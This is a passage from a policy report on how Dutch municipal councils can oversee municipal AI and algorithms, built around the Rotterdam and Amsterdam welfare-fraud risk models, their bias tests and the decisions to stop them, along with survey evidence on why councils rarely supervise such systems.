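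A council can set general terms for how staff use AI assistants, since it cannot approve every use and a complete ban might move the use to private phones, where the municipality cannot see it. The council can decide what personal data staff may never enter, whether they may use an assistant to assess individual residents, and which actions an agent may take only after a person agrees. Once a year, the executive can report which tools it allows, what staff mainly use them for and how many data leaks occurred. If staff begin to use an assistant regularly for a task that affects residents, the executive should treat that use as a new system and start with the problem statement.

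### Who decides whether a system continues?

The executive should be able to suspend a system immediately, without waiting for a council meeting. But if it did so because the system had broken a limit set by the council, the council should decide whether and on what conditions the system returns to use.

A system that never causes a scandal can stay in use for decades because nobody proposes to end it. To prevent this, the council can give its approval an expiry date. Three years would be reasonable, since the Ministerie van BZK considers it good practice to review a data protection assessment every three years even if nothing has changed. Many supplier contracts also run for about that long. The executive should present its evaluation well before the next tender, so that the council can still choose an alternative and no service stops by accident.

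The council should set the evaluation criteria before the system starts, because afterwards someone can usually find a figure that looks good. The evaluation should at least ask whether the system achieved its purpose, stayed within its error limits and treated groups fairly, and whether an alternative would now do better. In the welfare example, the simplest alternative is to investigate 300 people at random, which would find about 9 irregular claims a year instead of 75.

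Some critics would choose the 9. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) concludes from more than ten years of research that risk profiling has systematically led to human rights violations, particularly in policing, social security and migration. If this is right, better monitoring may not be enough, and a council should be prepared to end even a system that meets all its targets. Public agencies told researchers for the Ministerie van BZK that risk selection helps them direct scarce staff to the files that need attention. Both can be right, because a method can save a lot of work and still harm the people it singles out. In the example, the council would have to decide whether the 66 extra irregular claims justify profiling 10,000 residents. Amsterdam gave up its welfare model after a pilot.

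### What happens to past decisions?

Switching a system off does not help the people it has already affected. From 1998 to 2018, the Dutch tax authority used a database called the Risk Analysis Model, which combined information from 69 sources on nearly all taxpayers, including nationality and criminal matters. The consultancy KPMG reported on it in February 2025, and the Auditdienst Rijk then had to investigate the tax authority's own analysis, so the government was still trying to establish what the system had done seven years after it ended.

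A municipality that withdraws a system because of errors or discrimination should look for the people affected, because they may not know they have anything to object to. The agencies in the 2025 study said that their decisions do not mention risk selection and that they do not keep or share its results. Discarding the results protects residents, because another department cannot treat an old flag as evidence against them. But if the system turns out to have discriminated, the agency may be unable to find the people it wronged. The municipality could instead store the flags, together with the model version and the threshold, in a closed archive that only investigators may open. Data protection law requires a good reason and a time limit for this, so the municipality should arrange it before the system starts.

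The right remedy depends on what happened after the system flagged the resident. If the municipality reclaimed money by mistake, it should correct the decision and repay the money without waiting for an objection. If it investigated and cleared the resident, there is no decision to correct, but the resident may deserve an explanation and an apology. The hardest case is a resident whose claim was irregular but whom the system selected on discriminatory grounds. A court may have to decide whether the municipality can keep the money. The council can still be more generous than the law requires, and it has to fund any redress the municipality offers. The council should also have the executive check that no other system still uses the old scores and that no supplier uses them to train the next model.

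## What do the welfare-fraud systems of Rotterdam and Amsterdam show?

Rotterdam used a welfare-fraud model for about four years before Amsterdam tried one on real applicants. In both cities, software trained on old investigations picked out claims that looked suspicious, and officials examined them. Rotterdam did little to check whom its model singled out, while Amsterdam checked repeatedly and abandoned its model after a pilot of a few months. Comparing the two helps show what careful testing can achieve and what a council still has to decide.

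### How Rotterdam scored welfare recipients

Every year, Rotterdam re-examines some of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. From 2017, it used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to choose some of those people. The journalists' collective Lighthouse Reports analysed the model for an investigation published with the magazine WIRED in March 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes how the model worked. The developers labelled people the city had already investigated by whether investigators had found a breach of the rules, deliberate or not. Software then searched for patterns that separated the two groups.

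The result was a set of 500 decision trees. Each tree is a chain of up to nine questions, such as whether the recipient is a woman, and the answers lead to a number. Each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors, and the program combines the numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The model used 315 details about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and case workers' comments on physical appearance. The city ranked recipients by score and selected an average of about 1,000 people from the top of the list.

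The city and the journalists disagree about what a high score led to. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a letter from the executive to the council, described the re-examination as a periodic interview, the same for people picked by the model and people picked at random. Separate fraud investigations used no algorithm. Lighthouse Reports found that some selected people had to hand over documents, others received home visits, and small errors had led to cuts and large repayments, which can happen even when an interview begins as routine.

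According to internal documents, the model was only 50% better than random selection. Rotterdam also investigated a random sample, which suggested that about 21% of recipients had broken some rule. If the rate was 50% higher among the people the model picked, about 32 of every 100 had an irregular claim and 68 did not. That is about two needless investigations for each irregular claim, compared with nearly four under random selection. A council might have considered this a worthwhile improvement, but it would also have wanted to know who the 68 were. The city's code contained a script to check whether the highest scores went too often to people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status, but Rotterdam confirmed that its staff had not used it.

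### What the Rotterdam council learned in 2021

The city's internal auditors reviewed the model before anyone outside did. They concluded that the developers had thought carefully about preventing bias and that the data contained no legally protected characteristics, such as nationality. The state secretary for the interior passed this on to parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (2021). But the model used gender, which Dutch equal treatment law protects, and anyone who read the list of inputs could have seen this.

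Rotterdam's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") in April 2021. The report found that the city had no complete list of its algorithms, nobody with final responsibility for them and no guidelines for evaluating them. The city did not check whether an algorithm did better than the older way of working. Nobody could reconstruct which ethical choices had gone into the welfare model, and recipients could not find out what part it had played in their invitation. The auditors also warned that low literacy might stand in for ethnic origin. The executive accepted all six of their recommendations.

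From then on, the council could have acted. Four days after publication, the trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) asked it to order an immediate halt to risk profiling in welfare until it was clear whether the city could do this lawfully. They complained that the executive had accepted the recommendations but carried on as before. They also reminded councillors of a case which shows that a council with a say will not always be the cautious party. In July 2019, the council had debated the use of the national system SyRI in two Rotterdam neighbourhoods. A majority thought it could continue, but the mayor stopped it because he doubted that it was legal. A court later rejected SyRI's legal basis.

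Two members of the national parliament also wanted the model stopped. They pointed out that it was still called a pilot after four years. The state secretary answered that municipalities were responsible for their own algorithms and that he had no overview of them. Rotterdam had told him that the project was not really a pilot any more.

In mid-2021, the city suspended the model. It told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had found bias it could not remove, despite changing the selection of variables four times. The audit, the union's letter and the questions in parliament had come shortly before, so it is hard to say which of these mattered most. The journalists cannot have caused the suspension, because they published almost two years later.

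### The reconstruction of 2023 and the second audit

It took the journalists nearly two years to obtain the model and its code. Rotterdam refused to give them the training data and sent charts of it instead, but the file behind the charts accidentally included the records themselves, without names. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, remarked that most municipalities are less forthcoming than Rotterdam was, even leaving aside the accidental release.

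The journalists had the model and the records, so they could change one fact about a person and see how the score changed. They made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. The "women" were 1.25 times as likely to be among the highest scores. People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be there as people with good Dutch. The model flagged more than five times as many people when the journalists gave everyone the profile of a migrant mother in financial trouble as when they gave everyone the profile of a single Dutch man.

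Age affected the score more than any other factor, and young people scored highest. But the training data contained only 52 people under 27, where a representative set would have had about 880, so the model learned its most important pattern from very few examples.

These tests show how the model responded to people's characteristics, but not how often it was wrong about them. The journalists didn't know which people in the data had actually broken a rule, so they could not rule out that some groups did make more mistakes in their paperwork. Rotterdam accepted the general finding of bias. Its staff had the model, the data and the outcomes from 2017 onward, so the council could have asked them to run better tests than the journalists did.

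After the suspension, a municipal team worked on a new model. The executive told the council on 27 June 2023 that it had paused this work. Three weeks later, a newspaper reported that the data protection authority was worried about the new model, and a councillor asked whether the city had learned from its mistakes. In September, according to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Jaarverslag Algoritmeadviesraad 2022-2023* (2024), the council received a copy of an internal evaluation that the city had shared in response to the authority's questions.

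The council did use its powers over the rules for future systems. It adopted a first version of the city's algorithm governance in 2022 and asked the audit office to investigate again. gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico’s AI* described the resulting 2024 report, *Kleur bekennen* ("showing your colours"), as considerably milder than its predecessor. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Afdoening toezegging ‘Rapport Rekenkamer Rotterdam-kleur bekennen, vervolgonderzoek naar toepassing algoritmes’* (2024), the responsible alderman reported back to a council committee on a promise he had made about the policy framework for algorithms. The city later revised its rules, partly because of the audit office's advice, and asked the council to adopt the new version. This is roughly how the control cycle should work, with an audit leading to new rules. But the first general rules came five years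 after the model went into use and a year after the city switched it off.

### Smart Check and its purpose

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, intending to avoid problems like Rotterdam's. The city later opened its files to Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Much of what follows comes from their joint investigation, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

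Amsterdam wanted to score new welfare applications, whereas Rotterdam had scored people who already received welfare. In Amsterdam, a case worker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank records or visit the applicant unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model to do the first screening instead of the case worker, so that fewer people would be investigated and a larger share of investigations would find something wrong. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

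The developers chose a type of model that lets people see how much each fact adds to the score. It used 15 facts, such as earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, but not gender, nationality, age or postcode. They trained it on 3,400 earlier investigations. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

A councillor can read a list of 15 inputs in a minute, but hardly a list of 315. Even a short list, though, doesn't reveal a weakness in Amsterdam's training data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while case workers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city also admitted that the label was partly a matter of opinion.

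### The panel of welfare recipients

In the autumn of 2021, the developers presented their plan to the Participatieraad, an advisory panel of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. They explained the data, the variables and the analysis of bias, and answered questions. After two more meetings, the panel advised the city in March 2022 to stop.

According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the panel had three objections. It considered year of birth and some other variables discriminatory. It thought the city was processing too much personal data given the small share of irregular applications, which it put at around 3%. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

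The developers removed year of birth and other variables that might discriminate, and continued the project. The panel influenced how the model worked but not whether the city would use it, and withdrew after six months. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, thought the panel would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" among its members about the benefits system. He may be partly right, but Anke van der Vliet, a longstanding member, recalled wanting to know whether the model would be to her advantage or disadvantage, which nobody could have told her in 2021.

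Benefit recipients outside Amsterdam shared the panel's distrust. In a study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, even a right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it. When Amsterdam surveyed residents in May 2023, 64% wanted a say in whether the municipality uses an algorithm, and 43% in how it is designed, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation in the use of algorithms by the municipality of Amsterdam*. Only 99 people completed the survey, so the percentages are rough.

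This was probably the best moment for the council to step in. An official advisory panel had objected in writing that the project lacked democratic control, the model had not yet processed a real application, and the city could have stopped the project at little expense. But the council could not act because it did not hear of the project until a year later. If the executive had been required to forward the advice of the panel, which the city has since abolished, councillors would have had the main arguments against the model in time to debate them.

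### The bias before the pilot

In May 2022, two months after the panel's advice, the developers ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts then investigated the flagged applications again, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published the results for people with and without Dutch nationality.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
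| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants in order who were wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Whether this is unfair, and to whom, depends on which row of the table is used to judge it. Of 100 non-Dutch applicants, the model wrongly flagged about 18, compared with 14 of 100 Dutch applicants. But flagged Dutch applicants were more likely to have been flagged wrongly than flagged non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports explains that no correction can make every row equal for both groups if applications from one group really need investigation more often.

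The city chose to equalise the third row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Someone who thinks a flag should mean the same for everybody would choose the second row. Both choices are reasonable, so by the criterion of reasonable disagreement, the decision belonged to the council.

On the city's chosen measure, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The developers made the same comparison for the case workers, which few governments do, and found that case workers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

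To correct the model, the developers changed how heavily each old case counted in training. Among the cases labelled worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. They did the opposite among the other cases. This made the model less likely to associate facts common among non-Western applicants with cases worth investigating.

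After this, the model wrongly flagged the two groups almost equally often. In the city's internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than the case workers. But the gap in the second row of the table had grown, and so had the difference between parents and other applicants, which the city had not looked at.

By early 2023, the developers had approval from the city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte. They had one determined critic, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally. He warned that equal treatment by nationality did not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, for example, and that such effects of combined characteristics would be hard to find. The city told the public in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive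 characteristics and judged applications better than staff.

### The bias in the pilot

Councillors learned of Smart Check in March 2023, just before the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a councillor for the Greens, felt the city was informing the council rather than asking it. Councillors could still have tabled a motion or demanded a delay. But they had only a few weeks to form an opinion on a system officials had been working on for years, and the test results they would have been shown were favourable.

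The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. The city says it ran from April to July or August 2023, while Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August. This time the model's output affected how employees handled applications. If it flagged one, one employee checked whether the application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. Lighthouse Reports found that the model also wrongly flagged parents more often. The city replied that it had not included parenthood in its analysis.

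Nobody has fully explained the reversal, and part of it may be chance. Suppose the model scored 800 men and 800 women. If it wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, the rate for women would be 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, the rate for women would again be 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 4% of the time. A council given a percentage such as "22% more often" should therefore also ask for the numbers of people behind it.

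The accounts of the model's usefulness also conflict. According to the city's evaluation, the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased in number and were hardly more likely to find anything. Its figures deserve some weight because the city ran the journalists' tests on the real data and sent back the totals. But the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, and the pilot had no parallel comparison group because the model had replaced the case workers' screening.

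Lighthouse Reports offers a likely reason for the extra investigations. A model trained on data in which more than half of the cases are suspicious will overestimate the share of suspicious cases among ordinary applicants, so a threshold of 0.56 was probably too low. The city could have raised the threshold, but that would not have explained the new bias.

### How Amsterdam stopped

In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the executive and the council to end the project. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city hadn't shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. De Koning and others on the project wanted about another year to test and improve the model. At the end of the month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the council that he had decided to stop the pilot.

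A council committee then received the evaluation in February 2024. GroenLinks and D66 asked for a technical session, and the developers explained the model to councillors in March. On 17 April, the council agreed with the alderman's decision. According to the city, the final decision was the council's, but by then the model had been out of use for months.

Councillors never heard exactly what the project had cost. When the journalists asked, the city estimated €500,000 for its own work and €35,000 for Deloitte. The projected savings were €2.4 million a year, so the spending was reasonable if the model had a fair chance of working. IJmker and a colleague wondered whether the city could have hired people to contact residents personally instead.

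### Did supervision work in Amsterdam?

There is a good case that Amsterdam's approach worked. The city set its criteria beforehand, tested the model on real applications, and stopped within months when it could not rule out discrimination, whereas Rotterdam used its model for four years. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits AI systems, told journalists that solutions require trial and error, and asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. On this view, it is normal for some pilots to fail while a city finds out whether a model works.

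The council contributed to this outcome even though it did not make the decision. Groot Wassink later told councillors that he would have found enormous bias very difficult to justify, and that some parties "would have rightly criticized" him for it. He was anticipating hard questions, as Bovens described. But another alderman might have granted the project its extra year, and the council had set no limit that would have prevented this.

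De Zwart and the panel believe that the project should never have passed the first decision. De Zwart acknowledges that the city used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend, but he still considers the plan "fundamentally a bad idea" because past data cannot justify suspecting people who have done nothing wrong. He would rather see an algorithm that finds residents who are entitled to welfare but do not apply.

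The city's reason for stopping supports this view. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the alderman stopped the project because it was not certain to meet the condition that it prevent unintended discrimination. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, considers it almost impossible to prevent discrimination in algorithms completely, and says one can only really establish it after it has happened. No model could have met a requirement of certainty, and the city could have known this in 2019. If it was willing to accept some risk, somebody had to decide how much.

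The strongest objection to de Zwart's position is that the case workers would fail the same test. Amsterdam has gone back to a process that, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flags women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the decision to stop "a bit like no decision" for this reason. The city promised a report on bias among its staff, then postponed it several times. Van der Vliet answered that the panel had always said the existing system discriminated. The city could have measured and corrected that bias without building a model, but it was prompted to look for it by the model.

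Algorithm Audit takes a position between the two. It accepts profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions, without protected characteristics such as gender. In its *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, a commission judged which of Rotterdam's variables were acceptable and advised adding random samples. A council could adopt such a list of acceptable variables as its terms for allowing profiling.

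The pilot showed whether Smart Check met the city's criteria, but it could not settle whether Amsterdam should profile applicants at all, and its failure made that question easy to avoid. IJmker said that the council had yet to decide what it thinks of profiling and what counts as bias, and she worried that her colleagues were too eager to move on. If the pilot had succeeded, the city would probably have extended the model to all applicants based on its test results. Democratic supervision was therefore weak in Amsterdam too, and conscientious officials and a cautious alderman contributed more to the good outcome than the council did.

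### What two large cities cannot show

Amsterdam had its own analytics team, several advisory bodies, a university nearby and half a million euros to spend on an experiment. A municipality of 30,000 residents has none of these. It would more likely buy a finished product, and it would have too few applications to detect a difference of 22% between men and women. The two cases therefore do not show that a smaller municipality would notice such a bias, let alone correct it.

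They are also unusual because outsiders can study them. When Lighthouse Reports first investigated such systems, Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to share its model, code and training details. Amsterdam handed over its files at once. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city was confident at the time that it had built a fair system. The cities that refused may have better or worse models. In 2021, the state secretary told parliament that he had received no signs of similar problems in other municipalities, but this was weak evidence because he had also said that he had no overview of what they used.

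A simpler tool, the Fraud Scorecard, may be a better guide to what happens in smaller municipalities. Amsterdam and Leiden, among others, used this scorecard, which dated back more than twenty years and judged welfare applicants partly by education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender. A municipality can run such a scorecard without data scientists, and councillors would not see it as artificial intelligence.

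## What keeps municipal councils from supervising AI?

Amsterdam's councillors heard about Smart Check a few weeks before its pilot. Councillors elsewhere may never hear of such a system, because most Dutch municipalities are not sure which systems they use. In March and April 2024, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens surveyed municipalities and the people responsible for supervising them. Those who answered its questions about algorithms and AI included 85 municipal organisations and 27 councillors.

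### What the municipalities answered

The authority gave the municipalities' answers exactly in the notes to its graphs and more loosely in its running text.

| Municipal organisations that | Graph notes | Running text |
|---|---|---|
| are sure they have an overview of their algorithms and AI systems | 28% (about 24 of 85) | just over 20% |
| share this overview or could share it | 26% (about 22) | just over 20% |
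| received findings or recommendations from supervisory bodies in the past three years | 11% (about 9) | about 10% |
| want clearer rules for democratic control | 92% (about 78) | more than 90% |

The percentages in the graph notes are more precise and therefore preferable. By either count, more than seven in ten municipalities were not certain they had an overview.

The second row combines municipalities that share their overview at least once a year, those that share it on request, and those that are only able to share it. So at most 26% send their council an overview every year, and the true figure may be far lower. But nearly as many municipalities could share an overview as had one, so secrecy seems to be a smaller problem than not having an overview.

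More than half of the small municipalities thought they used at most ten systems, while several others thought they used more than a hundred. Almost three quarters called their estimate uncertain or very uncertain. One said that in the past it had not always known whether a new application involved AI.

Roughly a quarter of the Netherlands' 340 or so municipalities took part. A municipality where nobody is responsible for AI is less likely to answer a survey about it, so the true proportion with an overview may well be lower than 28%.

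### What 27 councillors can show

Three quarters of the councillors, only some 20 people, agreed that AI does not really come up in the council. Just as many thought the council could not supervise AI properly. More than half saw low priority, unfamiliarity with the role of AI and lack of knowledge as obstacles.

The country has more than 8,000 councillors. Even if the authority had drawn these 27 at random, a result of 75% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so the true figure could be between 59% and 91%. But the 27 chose to answer, which may have introduced a bias that no formula corrects for. Councillors interested in AI probably answered more often than others. They are also the most likely to raise the subject, so other councils may discuss it even less. Or the survey may have attracted people who were annoyed with their council, in which case the result is too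 pessimistic.

The answers are better evidence of which obstacles exist than of how common they are. If even one councillor believes that AI is not the council's business, it is worth finding out why. The answers cannot show whether large councils supervise AI better than small ones, or whether trained councillors do better than untrained ones.

### Other Dutch studies

The Rathenau Instituut had reached a similar conclusion four years earlier using different methods. Its 2020 report, requested by the national associations of municipalities, councillors and council clerks, found that councils rarely debated the effects of digital technology, even in municipalities that made heavy use of data and algorithms. The institute interviewed ten councillors, five aldermen and eight clerks and support staff, and searched the minutes of council and committee debates for keywords. A keyword search can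 miss a debate about parking fines in which nobody mentions software, but the interviews supported the same finding.

The digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom studied the ten largest municipalities twice. Its 2022 study, on personal data in general, found that most did not account to their council for how they used such data. For the follow-up, *AVG Onderzoek*, Bagchi (2025) requested the impact assessments for algorithms that detect fraud or profile people in social services and enforcement. Eight of the ten missed the legal deadline for deciding on the request. Some assessments did not exist, and others covered too little.

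The 2025 study did not examine councils, but a municipality that cannot produce an assessment within the legal deadline will also struggle to produce it for a councillor before next week's meeting. Bits of Freedom, which campaigns for more transparency, may judge the content of an assessment severely, but a missed deadline leaves little room for interpretation. The ten municipalities in the study also have larger staffs than the rest, so smaller ones may find such requests even harder.

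The studies measured different things, so they cannot show whether supervision improved between 2020 and 2025. They are also all Dutch. Researchers have described similar shortages of money and expertise in American and Canadian municipalities, but mostly among officials, so it is unclear how far the findings about councillors apply there.

### Without an overview, nobody asks

Councillors can't ask about a system they don't know exists. Residents can see a scan car in the street, and they complain to councillors about wrongful fines, but they don't see risk scores. A welfare recipient who has to hand over bank statements will complain about the letter or the official, which gives the councillor no reason to ask about software. Councillors therefore learn about hidden systems mainly from the press. The Rathenau Instituut found that when councillors did ask questions, they often did so after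 media reports of abuses or risks.

Councillors who want an overview of the algorithms their city uses don't always get one. In 2023, a councillor in Almere proposed that the city set up its own algorithm register. The motion failed, and the executive chose to join the national register instead. In May 2024, Nijmegen's executive wrote to its council that the city would join too. When Bagchi checked in 2025, Almere had registered one algorithm and Nijmegen none. Such a promise is easy to forget unless a councillor sets a date to check it.

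Every municipality must have a data protection officer who checks internally whether it follows privacy law. A council could use the officer's reports to see which systems have already raised concerns. But according to written questions in the Tweede Kamer (2022), research had found that these officers report quarterly in some municipalities, annually in others, and not at all in still others.

In Breda, for example, the municipality used dragnet methods to look for fraud and organised crime in poor neighbourhoods, which led to intrusive home visits. It ignored the advice of its own data protection officer, and later told the investigative website Follow the Money that it had carried on despite knowing it had no legal basis. If the officer's advice had also gone to the council, councillors would have had a reason to ask questions. However, a data protection officer's reports cover only personal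 data.

Officials can also end up waiting for rules before they list the municipality's AI systems, while the council waits for that list before it makes rules. Nearly all the municipalities in the survey wanted clearer rules for democratic control, preferably ones that leave little to interpretation. A council can set many of these rules itself, but one councillor told the authority that a lot was going on and nobody seemed to have an overview, so the council could not do its job.

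### What counts as an algorithm?

Municipalities fail to list all their algorithms when they define the term too narrowly or too broadly. In *Hoe gemeenten besluiten over algoritmen & mensenrechten*, Choi, van Eck and Hukshorn (2021) studied for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights how municipalities decide to use algorithms. Some municipalities they approached for interviews replied that they used none, because they were thinking only of software that learns and had forgotten the algorithms in their standard packages. A respondent to the 2024 survey wrote that every automated application consists of algorithms, so it was not feasible to map them.

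Differing definitions probably also explain part of why some small municipalities count ten systems and others a hundred. Respondents complained that the existing frameworks were extremely vague, and that assigning algorithms to categories was complex and, above all, subjective.

The authority solves this by looking at the effects of a system's output. A council can do the same by asking, in ordinary words, for a list of every system that ranks, selects, scores or makes decisions about residents, businesses or streets, whether or not staff call it AI. This would include the old Fraud Scorecard but not a spreadsheet that adds up the budget. Officials should also list any doubtful cases and mark them as doubtful, because a system they leave out will not come up again.

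### Part-time councillors and a subject that is everywhere

A Dutch council has between 9 and 45 part-time members, divided among several parties. In a party group of two, the same person may have to follow welfare, finance and digital affairs. AI is hard for such a small group to follow because it turns up in every policy field. Supervising its use in welfare, for example, requires knowing both that software picks the files and what a home visit means to a family, and that knowledge may be split between two councillors. Groups can hire assistants, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens called the average yearly budget for this very limited.

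The workload depends on how many systems a council tries to review. If a municipality has 40 systems that affect residents and the council reviews each one every three years, it reviews 13 or 14 a year, which is more than one a month. Few councils would keep that up. If the council reviews only the ten that select or score people, it has three or four a year, which seems manageable.

Many councillors also think they know too little to take part. A clerk told the Rathenau Instituut that councillors often find digital subjects too specialised. The institute considers this a misunderstanding, because councillors have to judge how a technology affects residents, which they can do without knowing how it works.

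It illustrates this with an information evening in a municipality that was experimenting with smart doorbells. One councillor said that he did not care about the doorbell, could not have an opinion about everything, and preferred to spend his time on problems such as residents' feelings of insecurity in vulnerable neighbourhoods. Later that evening he learned that most of these doorbells also film the public road, including neighbours and passers-by, and that the recordings go to Amazon's servers in America. He then wanted a council debate. He needed no technical training to see why this mattered. A single anecdote cannot show that explaining what a system does would work as well for a risk-selection model, whose effects are harder to describe than a camera's.

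Ignorance can also make councillors too cautious. One respondent to the 2024 survey wrote that councillors know nothing about AI, find it scary and resist it. Such a council might reject a system that helps people in debt, and would struggle to explain why.

When councillors do ask about a system, they usually ask about privacy. According to the Rathenau Instituut, the executive often replies that it follows data protection law and will anonymise the data as far as possible, which soon satisfies most councillors. The institute says councillors reflexively ask what the municipality may do, when they could ask what they want it to do. Officials' procedures encourage this focus on privacy. Choi and colleagues found that municipalities generally had a procedure for checking data protection but not yet one for other human rights. A system that uses no personal data may therefore get no legal check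 at all. Software that decides which streets are repaired first, for example, may use no data about individuals but still leave one neighbourhood waiting longer than another.

### Who answers for a shared system?

Dutch municipalities share many of their tasks. Five municipalities in the province of Zeeland, for example, work together as De Bevelanden. Choi and colleagues interviewed twelve municipalities and partnerships, including De Bevelanden, and found so many such arrangements that it was not always clear which body was responsible for what. They called this "administrative spaghetti" and concluded that it makes it harder to take clear decisions about technology and to account for them.

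Suppose five municipalities run a joint welfare department, governed by a board of one alderman from each. The department buys a risk-selection system. One council wants no more than four needless investigations for each irregular claim, and another would accept six. The system has a single threshold, so the councils cannot each set their own. Each council can question only its own alderman, who can truthfully reply that the board decided and that he has one vote out of five. The department's director knows the most about the system but does not answer to any of the councils. If the department has outsourced the work to a company, there is another layer between the councils and the system.

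The councils can prevent some of this by agreeing, when they set up the partnership or renew its terms, on who reports to them about AI and what the report must contain. They could also have a joint committee of councillors question the director on behalf of all five. But they would still have to agree on a threshold, and a council that loses the argument has to accept a system it considers too harsh or leave the partnership. Sharing tasks has this drawback in general, and small municipalities may accept it because they could not afford the specialists alone.

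Standard software has a similar effect without any formal partnership. As Choi and colleagues note, the supplier has already interpreted the national rules for every municipality that uses the software, so a councillor may be told that it cannot work differently in their municipality.

The twelve municipalities are not representative, because Choi and colleagues looked for ones that had been working on innovation for some years. They also spoke to staff, not councillors. Their study explains how responsibility gets lost, but not how often this happens. Less experienced municipalities may use fewer advanced systems, but they probably have no clearer idea of who is responsible for those systems.

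### A matter for the director?

The remaining obstacle is the belief that AI is part of running the office, like payroll. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2024), the Dutch original of the survey report, quotes one councillor who considered carrying out policy a matter for the director of the civil service. In the councillor's view, one can hold the director to account for how well the organisation works, but not directly for the tools it uses.

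A council does not manage the staff, but the executive answers to it for what officials do with software. A councillor who wants to know why a system flags so many people can therefore ask the responsible alderman.

Aldermen have their own reasons for calling AI a matter of implementation. Those who spoke to the Rathenau Instituut valued councillors' involvement but did not want them to do the alderman's job. Some officials do not expect the council to be involved at all. One municipal organisation asked the authority why the survey mentioned residents and the council, and whether involving them would soon be a legal obligation.

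How officials classify an AI system affects which documents reach the council. If they classify it as office management, the IT department sends the proposal to management, and the council may see only a line in the budget. Sometimes not even the executive decides. According to Bagchi, Amsterdam's audit office found in 2023 that the city's governing bodies did not make the difficult decisions about whether to use certain algorithms, although the audit office considered these decisions political.

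Municipal attitudes to AI may be changing. The municipalities that Choi and colleagues interviewed in 2021 were starting to ask which public interest a new application served, as well as what it cost. Several said the childcare benefits scandal had made them more aware of discrimination. In February 2025, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote that municipal organisations had regarded AI as office management "until recently". It did not say how many had changed their view, and it still found that government AI was too often outside democratic control.

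### Question lists and training

Lists of questions are easy to make, and councillors have had some for years. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' short guide *Gemeenten en privacy* (2022) reduces the discussion of privacy to three simple questions, because it otherwise soon becomes technical and legal. In a broader framework that the Rathenau Instituut published in 2020, councillors first state the goal of the policy and ask whether the municipality could achieve it in another way. Before choosing, they then find out what the municipality can still influence, list the likely benefits and harms, and work out how each possible intervention would change these.

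In 2024, a councillor nevertheless asked the authority whether a sample list of questions existed. This is only one case, but it suggests that a list on a website does not reach everyone who needs it.

The Rathenau Instituut tried its framework on two focus groups of councillors. They said that it took effort but gave them something to hold on to. It also became clear that a councillor can hardly collect all the information alone. Better questions are therefore of limited use if the executive has no answers. A council without an overview could begin with questions that show where the gaps are:

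- Which systems rank, select or score residents or neighbourhoods, or make decisions about them?
- Which alderman answers for each system, and does the municipality share it with others?
- What happens to a resident whom the system picks out?
- Who decided to use it, when, and what else did they consider?
- Which of these questions can the executive not answer yet, and when will it be able to?

The last question is useful because it turns ignorance into a promise with a date.

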